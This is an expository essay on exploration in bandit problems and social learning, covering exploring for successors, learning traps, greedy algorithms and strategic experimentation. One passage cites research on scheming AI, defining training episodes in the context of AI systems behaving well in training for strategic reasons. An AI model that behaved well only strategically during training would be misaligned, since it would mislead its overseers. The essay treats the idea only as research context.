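# Exploration by learning agents whose experience informs later agents

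## What does it mean to explore for a successor?

In the study of learning and decision-making, exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present information. Exploration means choosing a different action, at least partly for what its outcome will reveal or in a way that reveals something. A diner exploits when she returns to a restaurant she knows and likes. She explores when she tries a new place with no reviews, even though she expects a slightly worse meal on average. Anyone who has to act and learn at the same time faces a trade-off between the two. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) traces research on this trade-off in economics, operations research and computer science back to the 1950s.

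In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions and adjusts later choices to the results, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. In the simplest case, the agent that explores also benefits. A diner who tries a new restaurant can go back if she likes it, but if she is passing through town, she may only leave a review. A successor is a later agent, model version or program run that can use the record an earlier one left. To explore for a successor is to accept a worse expected result now because the successor will be able to use what the trial reveals. This motive is hard to establish, since an agent can leave useful information behind for other reasons.

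### Bandits, episodes and the value of information

The standard model of the trade-off is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines, each with an unknown average payout, and on every turn picks one "arm" and sees what it pays. She does not see what the other arms would have paid, which Slivkins gives as the reason exploration is necessary. Researchers usually score a strategy by its regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. The early motivation came from medicine, where statisticians wanted trials that produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Most of the people who benefit from such a trial are not the patients who took the unproven drug.

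A trial's value of information is what the trial is worth beyond its immediate payoff. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) treats exploration as an investment, in which the agent gives up some reward now for information that brings more reward on every later turn. The information helps only if some possible outcome of the trial would change a later choice, so even a surprising result has no value in this sense if nobody can act on it.

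An agent can be rewarded for surprise without exploring. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), a formal treatment of rewards for curiosity, gives the example of an alarm and a display. The agent does not know whether or when the alarm will ring. The display's outputs are hard to predict, but there is no unknown mechanism behind them for the agent to learn. An agent that earns reward for unpredictable observations can still earn it from the display.

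Definitions also differ on whether exploration needs an aim. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) defines it as selecting actions with the aim of acquiring information about the environment. This is reasonable for a single agent, but it excludes random trials, from which a successor can learn as much as from deliberate ones. The broader definition above includes both and treats the aim as a separate question.

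An episode is the stretch of activity over which an agent's reward is added up, so it determines what counts as the agent's own reward. In practice, people use the word more loosely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training for strategic reasons, separates two senses. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit that a designer picks, such as one game of chess or one user's conversation with a chatbot. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training directly pushes the system to collect reward. The two often coincide, but Carlsmith warns against assuming they do.

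### What successors inherit

Information reaches a successor through a record, and records come in several forms.

A shared history is a list of what earlier agents chose and what they got, such as a collection of restaurant reviews. Successors draw their own conclusions from these outcomes. Full access to the history is a strong assumption in general, but *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), a mathematical study of agents who learn from one another's results, notes that online platforms often provide it by aggregating user reviews. Successors in that model need only the number of times agents have tried each option and its average reward.

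A successor can also be trained on traces, which are step-by-step logs of what an agent did and what followed. Suppose a company trains the next version of its chatbot on the old version's conversations. Training adjusts the new version's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behavior, so whatever the old version found out is passed on only as a changed tendency to act. The new version doesn't read the conversations the way a diner reads reviews. The company also decides which logs to use and which behavior to reward, so an informative trial may have no effect on the successor.

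The third form is written notes, such as a nurse's handover sheet at the end of a shift or a text file that an AI agent leaves for its next run. Notes contain whatever their author thought worth writing down. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents (programs in which the kind of AI system behind chatbots picks the actions), traces a development from faithful recording, through the correction of errors, to general rules abstracted from many runs. These rules are compact and can apply in situations the author never met, but they can also be wrong. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well such agents learn from experience in unfamiliar games, describes a system called EvoTest that tried one combination of gems and failed. The system's later prompt included an instruction not to test other combinations, even ones the agent had never tried. A bare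 history would have shown one failure and left the other combinations open, whereas this note reduced the next agent's exploration.

### The same trial for different reasons

Suppose an agent tries an unfamiliar option, does badly, and leaves a record from which its successors profit. At least three explanations fit.

An agent may inform others by accident, when it takes the option that looks best to it or picks one at random and others learn from the result. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one deciding. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from others' choices, describes an externality in the production of new information, in which agents do not take into account what later agents gain from seeing their payoffs. Random trials also count as accidental. A common bandit algorithm picks an arm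 at random with some small probability on each turn. Its designer may have successors in mind, but the algorithm would pick the same way if there were none.

An agent may also explore to increase its own later reward. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, agents face the same slot machines or the same small maze for several consecutive rounds and remember earlier rounds. An agent that gives up reward early can earn more later, and its training objective counts the later reward. Another agent that reads the log also benefits, but the first agent didn't explore for that reason.

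The remaining explanation is that the agent made the trial because successors would benefit, and would not have made it otherwise. Much of the economic theory assumes that agents never explore for this reason. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026), for instance, assumes that agents maximize their own reward without caring how their exploration benefits future agents, and studies how someone else could still get them to explore.

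In principle, two changes to the situation would tell these cases apart. If the agent no longer has later turns of its own, exploration for its own later reward should stop. If it has those turns but its successors can't access the record, exploration for successors should stop. Under either change, the agent would still produce information by accident. The test is imperfect because the agent has to know that the situation has changed, and it may keep exploring out of a habit it acquired when it had later turns. An agent may also explore for a mix of reasons.

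Actual experiments are often mixed in this way. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one language model play several games for 20 rounds each. One was a "discovery" game, in which one agent's trial of an unknown option informs everyone. Exploring in that game is a public good, because all ten can benefit from a trial that only one of them makes. But each copy keeps playing, so an early trial may benefit the agent that makes it as well as the other nine. A willingness to explore in that game would not show which of these benefits led to it.

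*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem, because its explorers gave up nothing to help a later agent. The researchers placed language models in simulated environments, such as a household, with no task and a limit of 100 steps, and instructed each model to gather whatever information it could. A summary of the findings then went into the prompt for a later stage that did have a task. In one comparison, a single fixed model performed all the later tasks, whichever model had explored, so one agent was plainly gathering information for another. But the explorer had no task to neglect, and it was following instructions. Helping a successor when it requires no sacrifice, or when it is the assignment, is a weaker form of exploring for a successor than accepting a worse result for the successor's sake.

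Whether reward counts as an agent's own later reward or a successor's also depends on the episode. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. (The agent passes on reward rather than information, but the structure is the same.) If each day's reward counts only for that day, an agent that gives is sacrificing its own reward for a successor's. If training in effect adds up reward over many days, the agent is increasing its own later reward, because tomorrow's agent is for this purpose the same agent. The observed choice is the same in both cases, so only the details of the training procedure settle which description is right.

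### A worked example

The simplest useful case has two options. The safe option always gives a reward of s = 0.5. With probability p = 0.3, the risky option always gives 1; otherwise it always gives 0, so an agent knows which kind it is after one trial. Tannira and Bettencourt use this case for a single agent, and it extends easily to successors.

The risky option yields an average reward of p = 0.3 and the safe option yields s = 0.5, so trying the risky option once lowers the expected reward by s − p = 0.2. N successors then each make one choice after seeing the result. If the risky option yielded 1, which happens with probability 0.3, each successor switches to it and gains 1 − s = 0.5. If it yielded 0, each successor takes the safe option, as it would have anyway, and loses nothing. The expected gain per successor is p(1 − s) = 0.15.

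A planner who weighs everyone equally compares the explorer's expected loss of 0.2 with a total expected gain of 0.15N for its N successors. Two successors gain 0.30 in total, so the trial is worth making if there are at least two. With ten successors the gain is 1.5, and the expected total over all eleven agents rises from 5.5 to 6.8. The planner never orders a second trial, because the first resolves the uncertainty. Delaying the trial reduces the total gain, because each turn that passes leaves one fewer agent to benefit.

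An individual agent may count its successors for less than itself. Let w be the weight it gives to each successor's reward, where 0 means no weight and 1 means as much as its own. If it has no later turns of its own, it tries the risky option when

s − p < wNp(1 − s).

With ten successors, this means w must be above about 0.13. With two, it must exceed 0.67, and with a hundred, just over 0.013 is enough. An agent with a single successor would need a w above 1.33, so it would have to value the successor more than itself. When many successors will read the result, even a very small regard for them can justify a trial.

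Biologists know an inequality of this form as Hamilton's rule. Under this rule, evolution favors a costly act that helps another individual when the cost is smaller than the benefit multiplied by the relatedness of the two. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) applies the rule to teams of robots, where a robot leaves its own best path when the weighted benefit to the others exceeds its own cost. A designer can give a robot a positive w without giving it anything like sympathy.

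The condition assumes that every successor sees the result and acts on it. If each has only an even chance of doing so, because notes get lost or nobody reads them, the expected gain per successor halves and the required w for ten successors doubles to about 0.27. If payoffs are noisy, a single trial is no longer conclusive, and the agent has to decide after each result whether another trial is worthwhile.

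An agent with later turns of its own can meet the condition even when w = 0. Tannira and Bettencourt give their agent a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the next turn counts γ as much as the present one, the turn after that γ², and so on without end. All later turns together count as much as γ/(1 − γ) present ones, and this quantity replaces wN in the condition. In the example, the lone agent tries the risky option once γ exceeds about 0.57. At γ = 0.9, it would do so even if the safe option's payoff were as high as about 0.81. This break-even payoff is called the Gittins index of the risky option, and the amount by which it exceeds the option's expected payoff of 0.3 is the value of information to this agent. If ten successors are watching, they gain as much from this trial as from one made for their benefit.

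A purely myopic agent counts only its own immediate reward, so both w and γ are zero. The right-hand side of the condition then vanishes, however large N is, and the agent takes the safe option because 0.5 is more than 0.3. This adds nothing to the record, since everyone already knew what the safe option pays, so the next myopic agent makes the same choice. In three cases out of ten, the risky option would have paid 1 every time, and eleven such agents in a row forgo 5.5 units in total, although none has misjudged its own interest. If p were above s, at 0.6 for example, the myopic agent would take the risky option because it looked best. That choice would be exploitation, even though successors would learn what they need to know from it.

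## Do self-interested agents in a sequence explore enough?

The eleven myopic agents in the worked example never tried the risky option because they all expected it to pay less. A sequence of such agents can also try the best option, have bad luck with it and give up on it for good after too few trials, which is a learning failure. Theorists have found settings where such failures are always possible, and others where self-interested agents learn almost as fast as any algorithm could.

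### One unlucky trial

Suppose two restaurants open in a town. A meal is good with probability 0.7 at the first and 0.5 at the second, and reviews score a good meal 1 and a bad one 0. A critic reviews one meal at each. Diners then arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews, go to the restaurant with the higher average score and post their own review.

With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the critic has a bad meal at the better restaurant and a good one at the worse. The first diner then compares an average of 0 with an average of 1 and picks the worse restaurant. Later reviews pull its average down toward 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it includes at least one good meal. So no diner tries the better restaurant, and each loses 0.2 in expected reward, or about 200 good meals over 1,000 diners.

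This way of failing alone adds an average of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 regret per diner, however many diners come, so total regret grows linearly with the number of diners. A good bandit algorithm's regret on the same problem grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

The trap arises because diners correct overestimates more reliably than underestimates. They keep going to a restaurant that luck has made look better than it is, so they learn its true quality. But if bad luck makes a restaurant look worse than it is, they may stop going, and then nobody writes the reviews that would correct the mistake.

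In computer science, the greedy algorithm is the rule of always choosing the option with the best average. A single program running it makes the same choices as a sequence of myopic agents who share a full history, so results about one apply to the other.

### More data, optimism and pessimism

Starting with more reviews makes a run of only bad meals at the better restaurant less likely, but it doesn't rule out failure. If ten critics had visited each restaurant, the probability of ten bad meals at the better one would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that failure can also follow a less extreme start.

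Their argument combines two independent events. In the first, the better arm's initial samples average somewhat less than the worse arm's true mean. In the second, the worse arm's running average never drops to that level. If both happen, no agent ever chooses the better arm. With N₀ initial samples, an average typically misses the true mean by about 1/√N₀, so the first event is common when the gap between the arms is no larger than that. The probability of the second event is roughly proportional to the distance between the worse arm's true mean and the level its running average must stay above. That distance is also about 1/√N₀.

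The probability of failure is therefore at least a constant times 1/√N₀ when the gap is that small. Quadrupling the number of samples only halves this bound. For larger gaps, the bound falls exponentially in N₀ times the square of the gap, and agents with enough initial data will usually identify the better arm. So with a lot of initial data, failure is mostly a risk when the options are close in value. Each wrong choice then loses little reward, but the agents keep making it.

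In Banihashem and colleagues' model, after n trials of an arm, agents may value it at anything within √(η/n) of its average, so a larger η allows a wider range. With η = 1 and 25 trials, the range extends 0.2 on either side of the average. Optimists use the top of the range and pessimists the bottom. The probability of failure falls exponentially as η rises, but for any fixed η it stays above zero however many agents arrive. A matching result for optimists shows that no stronger general bound on failure is possible. To keep regret low as the number of agents T grows, η has to grow in proportion to log T. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, uses this extreme level of optimism.

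Pessimism doesn't help, however strong it is. A pessimist lowers its estimate of an arm more when the arm has had fewer trials, so a neglected arm looks even worse. The lower bound on the probability of failure is of the same order for pessimists as for agents who compare averages, even if some are far more pessimistic than others.

If each agent is an optimist with probability q, the long-run loss is about as low as if everyone were optimistic, even if the others are pessimists or hold any other view within the permitted range. The optimists inform others by accident, in the terms of the previous section: they try the better arm often enough to give it a good record, and the others then choose it too. This takes longer when q is smaller.

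The failures also occur among agents who reason perfectly from correct beliefs. Suppose nature draws the two arms' average rewards from a known distribution, under which arm 1 has an expected reward of 0.6 and arm 2 of 0.5. Banihashem and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.1, no agent ever tries arm 2. The proof is short:

1. Let Z be arm 1's expected lead over arm 2, given the record so far. It starts at 0.1.
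2. Because the agents' beliefs are correct, the evidence moves Z up or down but doesn't change its average. Averaged over all possible histories, it is still 0.1 when someone first tries arm 2, or at the end if nobody does.
3. An agent tries arm 2 only when Z has fallen to 0 or below, so these histories contribute nothing positive to the average.
4. The remaining histories must supply the whole 0.1. Since Z can't exceed 1, they must have a total probability of at least 0.1.

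This is only a minimum. In the safe-or-risky example, the safe option's lead was 0.2, but the probability that nobody tried the other option was 1. Ignoring arm 2 does harm only if arm 2 is better. If the distribution gives some weight to every combination of average rewards, arm 2 is clearly better in a fixed share of the cases in which nobody tries it, and the expected loss again grows linearly.

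Banihashem and colleagues extend most of these results to more than two arms. They also ran simulations 1,000 times each, with average rewards such as 0.55 against 0.45 and 0.51 against 0.49. Failures were substantial within 1,000 rounds and were more frequent the less optimistic the agents were.

### Agents who make several decisions

People often make more than one choice before they move on, which gives them a selfish reason to explore. Someone writing a CV with a chatbot, for example, may try several prompts, keep the best result and tell others what worked. If each of a million users explores a little, the shared record might contain enough trials to prevent a learning failure.

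*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* tests this idea in a model where each agent makes m decisions in a row and then leaves. Each of two arms pays 0 or 1 with an unknown success rate, and every agent sees the full history. The agents share a Beta prior for each arm. A Beta(α, β) prior is equivalent to having already seen α successes and β failures, so after s successes and f failures the expected reward is (α + s)/(α + β + s + f). Choosing an arm carries a small selection cost, which represents time or effort, and an agent can skip a turn for a payoff of zero. Each agent plans its episode to maximize its own objective, which may be the sum of its rewards, the best of them, the worst, or any other function that ignores their order and never falls when a reward rises.

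In this model, agents don't explore enough within their episodes. An agent has a reason to start with the worse-looking arm only if a success could make that arm worth choosing later in the episode, and it can see at most m − 1 successes before its last decision. Once an arm's record is so poor that even m − 1 straight successes would leave it looking worse than the other arm, the agent has no reason to start with it. The next agent has the same record of that arm and the same number of decisions, so it has no reason to start with it either.

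For example, suppose the better arm starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, under which every success rate is equally likely, and the other arm's expected reward stays above 0.5. If the better arm fails the first m times agents try it, its expected reward falls to 1/(m + 2). Even another m − 1 successes would raise this only to m/(2m + 1), which is just under 0.5. The other arm therefore looks better to every later agent, and none of them tries the better arm. If the better arm's true success rate is 0.7, the probability that its first m tries all fail is 0.09 for m = 2 and about 0.0024 for m = 5.

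The general theorem holds for every pair of Beta priors with different means and every fixed episode length, as long as the selection cost is small enough. With positive probability, one arm is better by a clear margin, yet all the agents together choose it at most a fixed number of times. Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior, therefore grows linearly with the number of agents. By comparison, the worst-case regret of a good algorithm grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundredfold increase in rounds raises it about tenfold.

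How much this matters in practice depends on m, because the theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as episodes get longer. In the small case above, with m = 20, the unlucky start has a probability of about 3.5 in 100 billion. The true probability of failure could be much higher than this bound, and how it changes with m is an open question. The result is a practical warning for agents who make a handful of attempts, but for agents who each make hundreds of decisions, it may describe only what happens after an extremely large number of agents.

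Self-interested agents do explore enough in some settings. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* gives the example of two arms with fixed rewards and agents who make two decisions each and care only about the larger reward. The first agent tries both arms, since repeating the first arm would gain it nothing and a disappointing reward from the second would do it no harm. Because the rewards are fixed, these two trials reveal to everyone what both arms yield.

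The selection cost matters for the same reason. Suppose rewards are again random, agents care only about their best result, and there is no option to skip. An agent whose first choice yields a reward of 1 can't improve on it, so it doesn't care what it does next. If such agents choose at random, they keep trying both arms, and the population learns which is better. The cost and the option to skip prevent this exploration, which brings the agent no benefit. The failure result therefore applies to agents for whom another trial has at least a tiny cost. Without that cost, the outcome depends on what an indifferent agent does, and even the slightest regard for successors would make it try the less familiar arm.

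### Choosing what to learn from

In a bandit problem, a trial produces both a reward and information. Liang and Mu studied agents who choose only among sources of information in *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018), later revised and published as *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (2020). Each agent chooses a source, makes one observation that everyone can see, and then predicts an unknown quantity ω. Its payoff increases with the accuracy of its own prediction. One of their examples is a community of depression researchers, each of whom can pick a different kind of measurement.

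Their simplest example has three sources:

- X₁ = ω + noise
- X₂ = 3ω + b + noise
- X₃ = b + noise

The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The agents don't know b either, and they care about it only because it helps them estimate ω. Source 1 measures ω directly. Source 2 responds to ω three times as strongly but also includes b, and source 3 measures b alone. Subtracting one observation of X₃ from one of X₂ leaves 3ω plus noise of variance 2, which gives an estimate of ω with an error variance of 2/9, or about 0.22. Two observations of X₁ give an error variance of 0.5, so the community should use sources 2 and 3.

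Suppose, however, that the agents start out very unsure about b, with a variance above 8, and consider it independent of ω. One observation of X₂ then estimates ω with an error variance of more than (8 + 1)/9 = 1, which is worse than X₁. X₃ alone gives no information about ω. The first agent therefore observes X₁. This doesn't reduce the uncertainty about b, so the second agent makes the same choice for the same reason, as does every later agent. Liang and Mu call this a learning trap.

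Unlike the restaurant trap, which requires bad luck, this one is certain given the starting beliefs. The agents here also eventually learn ω, but they need 2.25 times as many observations to reach the same accuracy. If source 2 responded to ω thirty times as strongly instead of three times, and b were uncertain enough to keep the agents away from that source, they would need 225 times as many.

Without source 1, the trap would not exist. Agents could learn ω only by learning b as well, and their own interest would lead them to the right mix of sources 2 and 3. Liang and Mu prove a general version of this result. Let K be the number of unknowns, counting ω and every quantity like b. If learning ω requires at least K sources, and one set of sources is the most efficient, self-interested agents approach the best long-run mix from any starting beliefs. If a set of fewer than K sources is enough,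 agents with unfavorable starting beliefs can get stuck on such a set even when a better one exists.

More precise measurement may not get agents out of this trap. In the example, an agent that can repeat its chosen observation a thousand times still prefers source 1, since repetition averages out the noise in X₂ but doesn't remove b. Letting each agent make two observations from different sources works, because the first agent then uses sources 2 and 3 together. In general, some number of observations per agent is always enough, though no single number works in every setting. In the bandit model, extra decisions didn't remove learning failures, because an unlucky record could make the better arm look so bad that no single agent would plan to try it. Here, the benefit of combining sources doesn't depend on luck, so an agent with enough observations to combine them does so. A funder can also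 get agents out of the trap by publishing a precise enough measurement of b, because agents then find source 2 worth using.

Learning traps also remain possible when agents care a little about their successors. Liang and Mu show this for agents that apply a small enough discount factor δ to their successors' payoffs, as the lone agent in the worked example did to its own later turns. In the earlier calculation, a very small regard for each successor could justify a trial if there were many of them. Here, successors' weights fall with distance, so at δ = 0.1 even an endless line of them has a combined weight of only about 0.11, compared with 1 for the agent's own payoff.

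### When greedy choice is enough

In the basic bandit model, trying one arm reveals nothing about the other. Suppose instead that the diners know one restaurant serves good meals at a rate of 0.7 and the other at 0.5, but not which is which. If they keep eating at the worse one, its average settles near 0.5, so they learn that the other is better and switch. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when such knowledge is enough, for any finite set of possible reward patterns. The greedy algorithm avoids linear regret if and only if the problem has a property they call partial identifiability. Problems with this property are easy enough that any other algorithm meeting a mild condition also succeeds.

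Variety among the cases that agents face can also replace deliberate exploration. Suppose doctors are choosing between two drugs, and current estimates favor drug A for most patients but drug B for older ones. Doctors who want only the best for their current patient will use both drugs, and the older patients' results will improve everyone's estimates of B without any doctor experimenting.

Researchers model this as a linear contextual bandit. Before each choice, the agent sees a list of numbers called the context, such as a patient's age and test results. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) proved in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that the greedy algorithm's regret grows at the lowest possible rate when there are two arms and the contexts vary enough, a condition they call covariate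 diversity. Their Greedy-First algorithm uses observed contexts and rewards to decide whether to stay greedy or start exploring.

Covariate diversity is a demanding condition. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* that it implies any linear decision rule, including the best one, would choose each arm in at least a fixed share of cases. The condition therefore excludes cases where one drug is worse for almost everyone.

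Kannan and colleagues use weaker assumptions. In their model, an adversary may pick the contexts to make learning as hard as possible, but nature then adds a small random disturbance with standard deviation σ to every number. The proof relies on two conditions, which such disturbances satisfy:

- **Diversity** means that the contexts vary in every direction, even among the cases in which the greedy algorithm chooses a given arm. Without it, the data might never reveal some of the weights.
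- **Margins** means that when an arm really is the best choice, there is a reasonable chance that the agent's estimates also rank it first, provided those estimates are already roughly right. This keeps agents returning to the arm.

If all arms share one set of weights, a trial of any arm gives information about every other, so diversity is enough without initial data. When each arm has its own weights, agents learn nothing about the other arms from a trial of one and can still abandon a good arm after a bad start, much as the diners did, so they need some initial samples of every arm. The number needed doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but Kannan and colleagues show that with too few samples, regret grows linearly with constant probability in some simple cases.

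The disturbances can be small, but learning is then slow. With shared weights and d numbers in each context, the bound on regret after T rounds is roughly √(Td)/σ². A bound above T is useless, since even an algorithm that learned nothing would lose an amount proportional to T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below T only after about 100,000 rounds when d = 10 and σ = 0.1.

*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves a stronger result, assuming similar variety and a known prior over the weights. The greedy algorithm's Bayesian regret matches that of the best algorithm for the same problem, up to factors that grow only as a power of log T. A designer who made some agents sacrifice their own results for later ones would therefore gain very little.

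This matters most when a sacrifice would be hard to defend. Kannan and colleagues give the examples of releasing a prisoner whom the estimates rate as dangerous, or giving a patient a drug that looks inferior, to learn something that may help other people later. They argue that in linear settings with slightly disturbed contexts, individual and collective interests need not conflict for long. Banihashem and colleagues call the assumptions behind such results very strong. The two papers don't contradict each other mathematically, because they describe different situations. Which one applies depends on how much one agent's case differs from the next. In the ordinary bandit, a special case, every round has the same context, so agents who all face the same task in the same circumstances are in the position of the diners.

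## What changes when long-lived agents can learn from one another?

The diners in the previous section ate once and left. People who live in the town and eat out every week can use what the others find when choosing later meals. Economists call this situation strategic experimentation. Several agents face the same bandit problem at the same time, see one another's choices and rewards, and care only about their own reward, now and later.

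Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the bandit problem to this setting and found two opposing effects. The first is free-riding. An agent that tries a risky option bears any loss alone, but every agent learns from the result. Each agent can therefore wait for others to try the option, so it explores less.

The encouragement effect works in the other direction. If an agent's trial goes well, the others become more optimistic and experiment more, and the agent can learn from what they find. The agent therefore experiments more now, to get that extra information sooner. It does this for its own later reward, though an observer might think it was exploring on the others' behalf.

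### How long to keep trying

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) presents a simpler model in which both effects are easier to examine. In one example, health authorities in different regions each decide how many patients should get an established drug and how many should get a new one. The new drug works either everywhere or nowhere, and the authorities see one another's results.

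In the model, a safe option pays s per unit of time. A risky option is either bad and never pays, or good and pays lump sums at random times. These arrive at an average rate λ and amount to g per unit of time on average, which is more than s. There are N agents, and each has one unit of effort at every moment to divide between the options. They all assign the same probability p to the risky option being good. A single payment proves that it is good, and everyone uses it from then on.

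As long as no payment arrives, p falls. If the agents together put K units of effort into a good option, it would pay at least one of them within a short time dt with probability Kλdt, so each moment without a payment is weak evidence that the option is bad. Bayes' rule gives

dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt.

The agents therefore have to decide how far to let p fall before they give up. A myopic agent gives up once the risky option's expected payoff gp is below s, which happens at p = s/g. An agent with a future has a reason to go on for longer. Let r be its discount rate, so that a larger r means less patience. By trying the risky option for a short time dt, it loses (s − gp)dt in expected reward. With probability λp dt it gets a payment, and from then on it earns g instead of s, an improvement worth (g − s)/r today. At the belief where the agent is about to stop, nothing else is at stake, because without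 a payment it goes back to the safe option for good. A lone agent therefore stops when

s − gp = λp(g − s)/r.

If N agents cooperate to maximize their total reward, all of them gain from a payment to any one of them, so the right-hand side is N times as large. With μ = r/λ, solving for p gives Keller and colleagues' formula for the stopping belief:

p*(N) = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

Take μ = 1, g = 1 and s = 0.5. A myopic agent stops at 1/2, a lone forward-looking agent at 1/3, two cooperating agents at 1/4 and four at 1/6. When g = 1, the equation behind the formula is the break-even case of the condition in the first section's worked example, with N/μ in place of wN.

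The stopping belief determines how often agents give up on a good option. Suppose they start at p = 1/2, or odds of 1 to 1 that the option is good. A lone agent stops when the odds fall to 1 to 2. Because a bad option never pays, the odds have halved when a good option would have had a 1/2 chance of paying nothing so far. The lone agent therefore abandons a good option half the time. Four cooperating agents stop at odds of 1 to 5, so they abandon a good option one time in five.

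### Why four agents stop where one would

Agents that act for themselves stop using the risky option before their belief falls to 1/6. At that belief, an agent using the risky option gives up 1/3 per unit of time in expected reward, while the chance of a payment is worth only 1/12 to each agent. The combined benefit to all four agents just covers the loss, but no single agent will give up 1/3 to gain 1/12.

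To find out what such agents do instead, Keller and colleagues look at Markov perfect equilibria, in which each agent's choice depends only on the current belief p and no agent can gain by changing its strategy. Exactly one such equilibrium is symmetric, meaning that all agents follow the same rule. In it, all experimentation stops at p = 1/3, where a lone agent would stop, however many agents there are. The total effort they put into the risky option before giving up is also the same as for a lone agent.

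They also spread this effort over a longer time. At beliefs somewhat above 1/3, each agent divides its effort between the options, putting just enough into the risky one to leave the others indifferent between the two. The table applies Keller and colleagues' formulas to the numbers above. An agent that always takes the safe option earns 0.5.

| | Lone agent | Four agents acting for themselves | Four cooperating agents |
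|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at which they stop | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total effort on the risky option at p = 0.4 | 1 | 0.18 | 4 |
| Expected payoff per agent at p = 0.4 | 0.5125 | 0.5137 | 0.5776 |
| Probability of giving up on a good option, starting from p = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

At p = 0.4, the four self-interested agents together experiment less than a fifth as much as one agent would alone. Each gains only 0.0012 over a lone agent, about 2 percent of what cooperation would have added.

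The agents do better in other equilibria, where one uses the risky option while the rest take the safe one and watch, and they later swap roles. Information then arrives faster, and the more evenly the agents share the experimentation, the faster it arrives. But if each agent changes roles only a finite number of times, one of them must be the last to experiment. Since nobody will experiment after it, that agent faces the same problem as a lone agent and stops at the same belief. Keller and colleagues avoid this with equilibria in which the agents swap infinitely often within a finite time, in smaller and smaller steps, so no agent is the last. The total amount of experimentation can then come close to the efficient amount, although it still takes too long.

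### When one agent's success encourages the others

The agents in this model live on and see everything, yet there is no encouragement effect. Keller and colleagues explain that the effect arises only if a trial makes the others more likely to experiment later and what they then find is useful to the agent that made the trial. In their model, the only result that makes the others more willing to experiment is a payment, and a payment settles the question, so the first agent has nothing left to learn from anyone.

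Keller and Rady (2009), in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, changed one assumption by letting a bad risky option also succeed occasionally, but less often than a good one. A success therefore raises p without bringing it to 1, much as one patient's recovery is evidence for a drug but doesn't prove that it works. Both conditions now hold, because a success brings the others back to the risky option and their results help the first agent decide whether to stay with it.

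Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this model, at least one agent keeps experimenting at beliefs where a lone agent would stop. A lone agent is indifferent at its stopping belief, because the expected gain from a payment exactly balances the cost of experimenting. If every agent in a group stopped at that belief, any one of them would do better to continue, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The agent that continued would face the same cost and the same chance of a payment as a lone agent, but a payment would be worth more to it, because the others would then experiment too and it could use their results at no cost.

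The proof doesn't establish how large the encouragement effect is, and in one worked example it is small. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) gives an example with five agents and a discount rate of 1. The safe option yields 1 per unit of time, and the risky one yields payoffs of 1.5 at a rate of 1 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. A lone agent stops experimenting when its belief that the risky option is good falls to 0.455, while five cooperating agents stop at 0.270. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, the five stop at 0.450. Encouragement therefore closes only about 3 percent of the gap between the lone agent and the cooperating group, and free-riding accounts for the rest.

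Adding agents strengthens both effects. In Keller and Rady's symmetric equilibrium, a larger group stops experimenting at a lower belief, but each member also has more reason to let the others experiment. Without further successes, the belief falls toward the stopping point but never reaches it, because the agents experiment so little as it gets close.

### Agents that respond to one another's choices

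In a Markov equilibrium, agents respond only to the current belief, so they don't punish an agent that leaves the experimenting to others. Hörner and colleagues instead let strategies depend on the whole history of who did what.

Suppose the belief is just above the point where cooperating agents would stop, and therefore below the point where a lone agent would. Every agent is supposed to use the risky option, and if one switches to the safe option, all the others do the same from then on. The agent that switched wouldn't want to continue alone at this belief, so all experimentation ends. Each agent is therefore choosing whether everyone experiments or no one does, and the only sacrifice it has to weigh is its own trial. A planner makes the same comparison, so the agent's choice matches the planner's.

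The threat to stop experimenting works only if it remains credible after good news. The others are still experimenting when the agent defects, and one of them may get a payment. If that payment raises the belief enough that the defector would use the risky option alone, the others can no longer deter the defector by stopping. Whether the threat works therefore depends on how much a single piece of news moves the belief.

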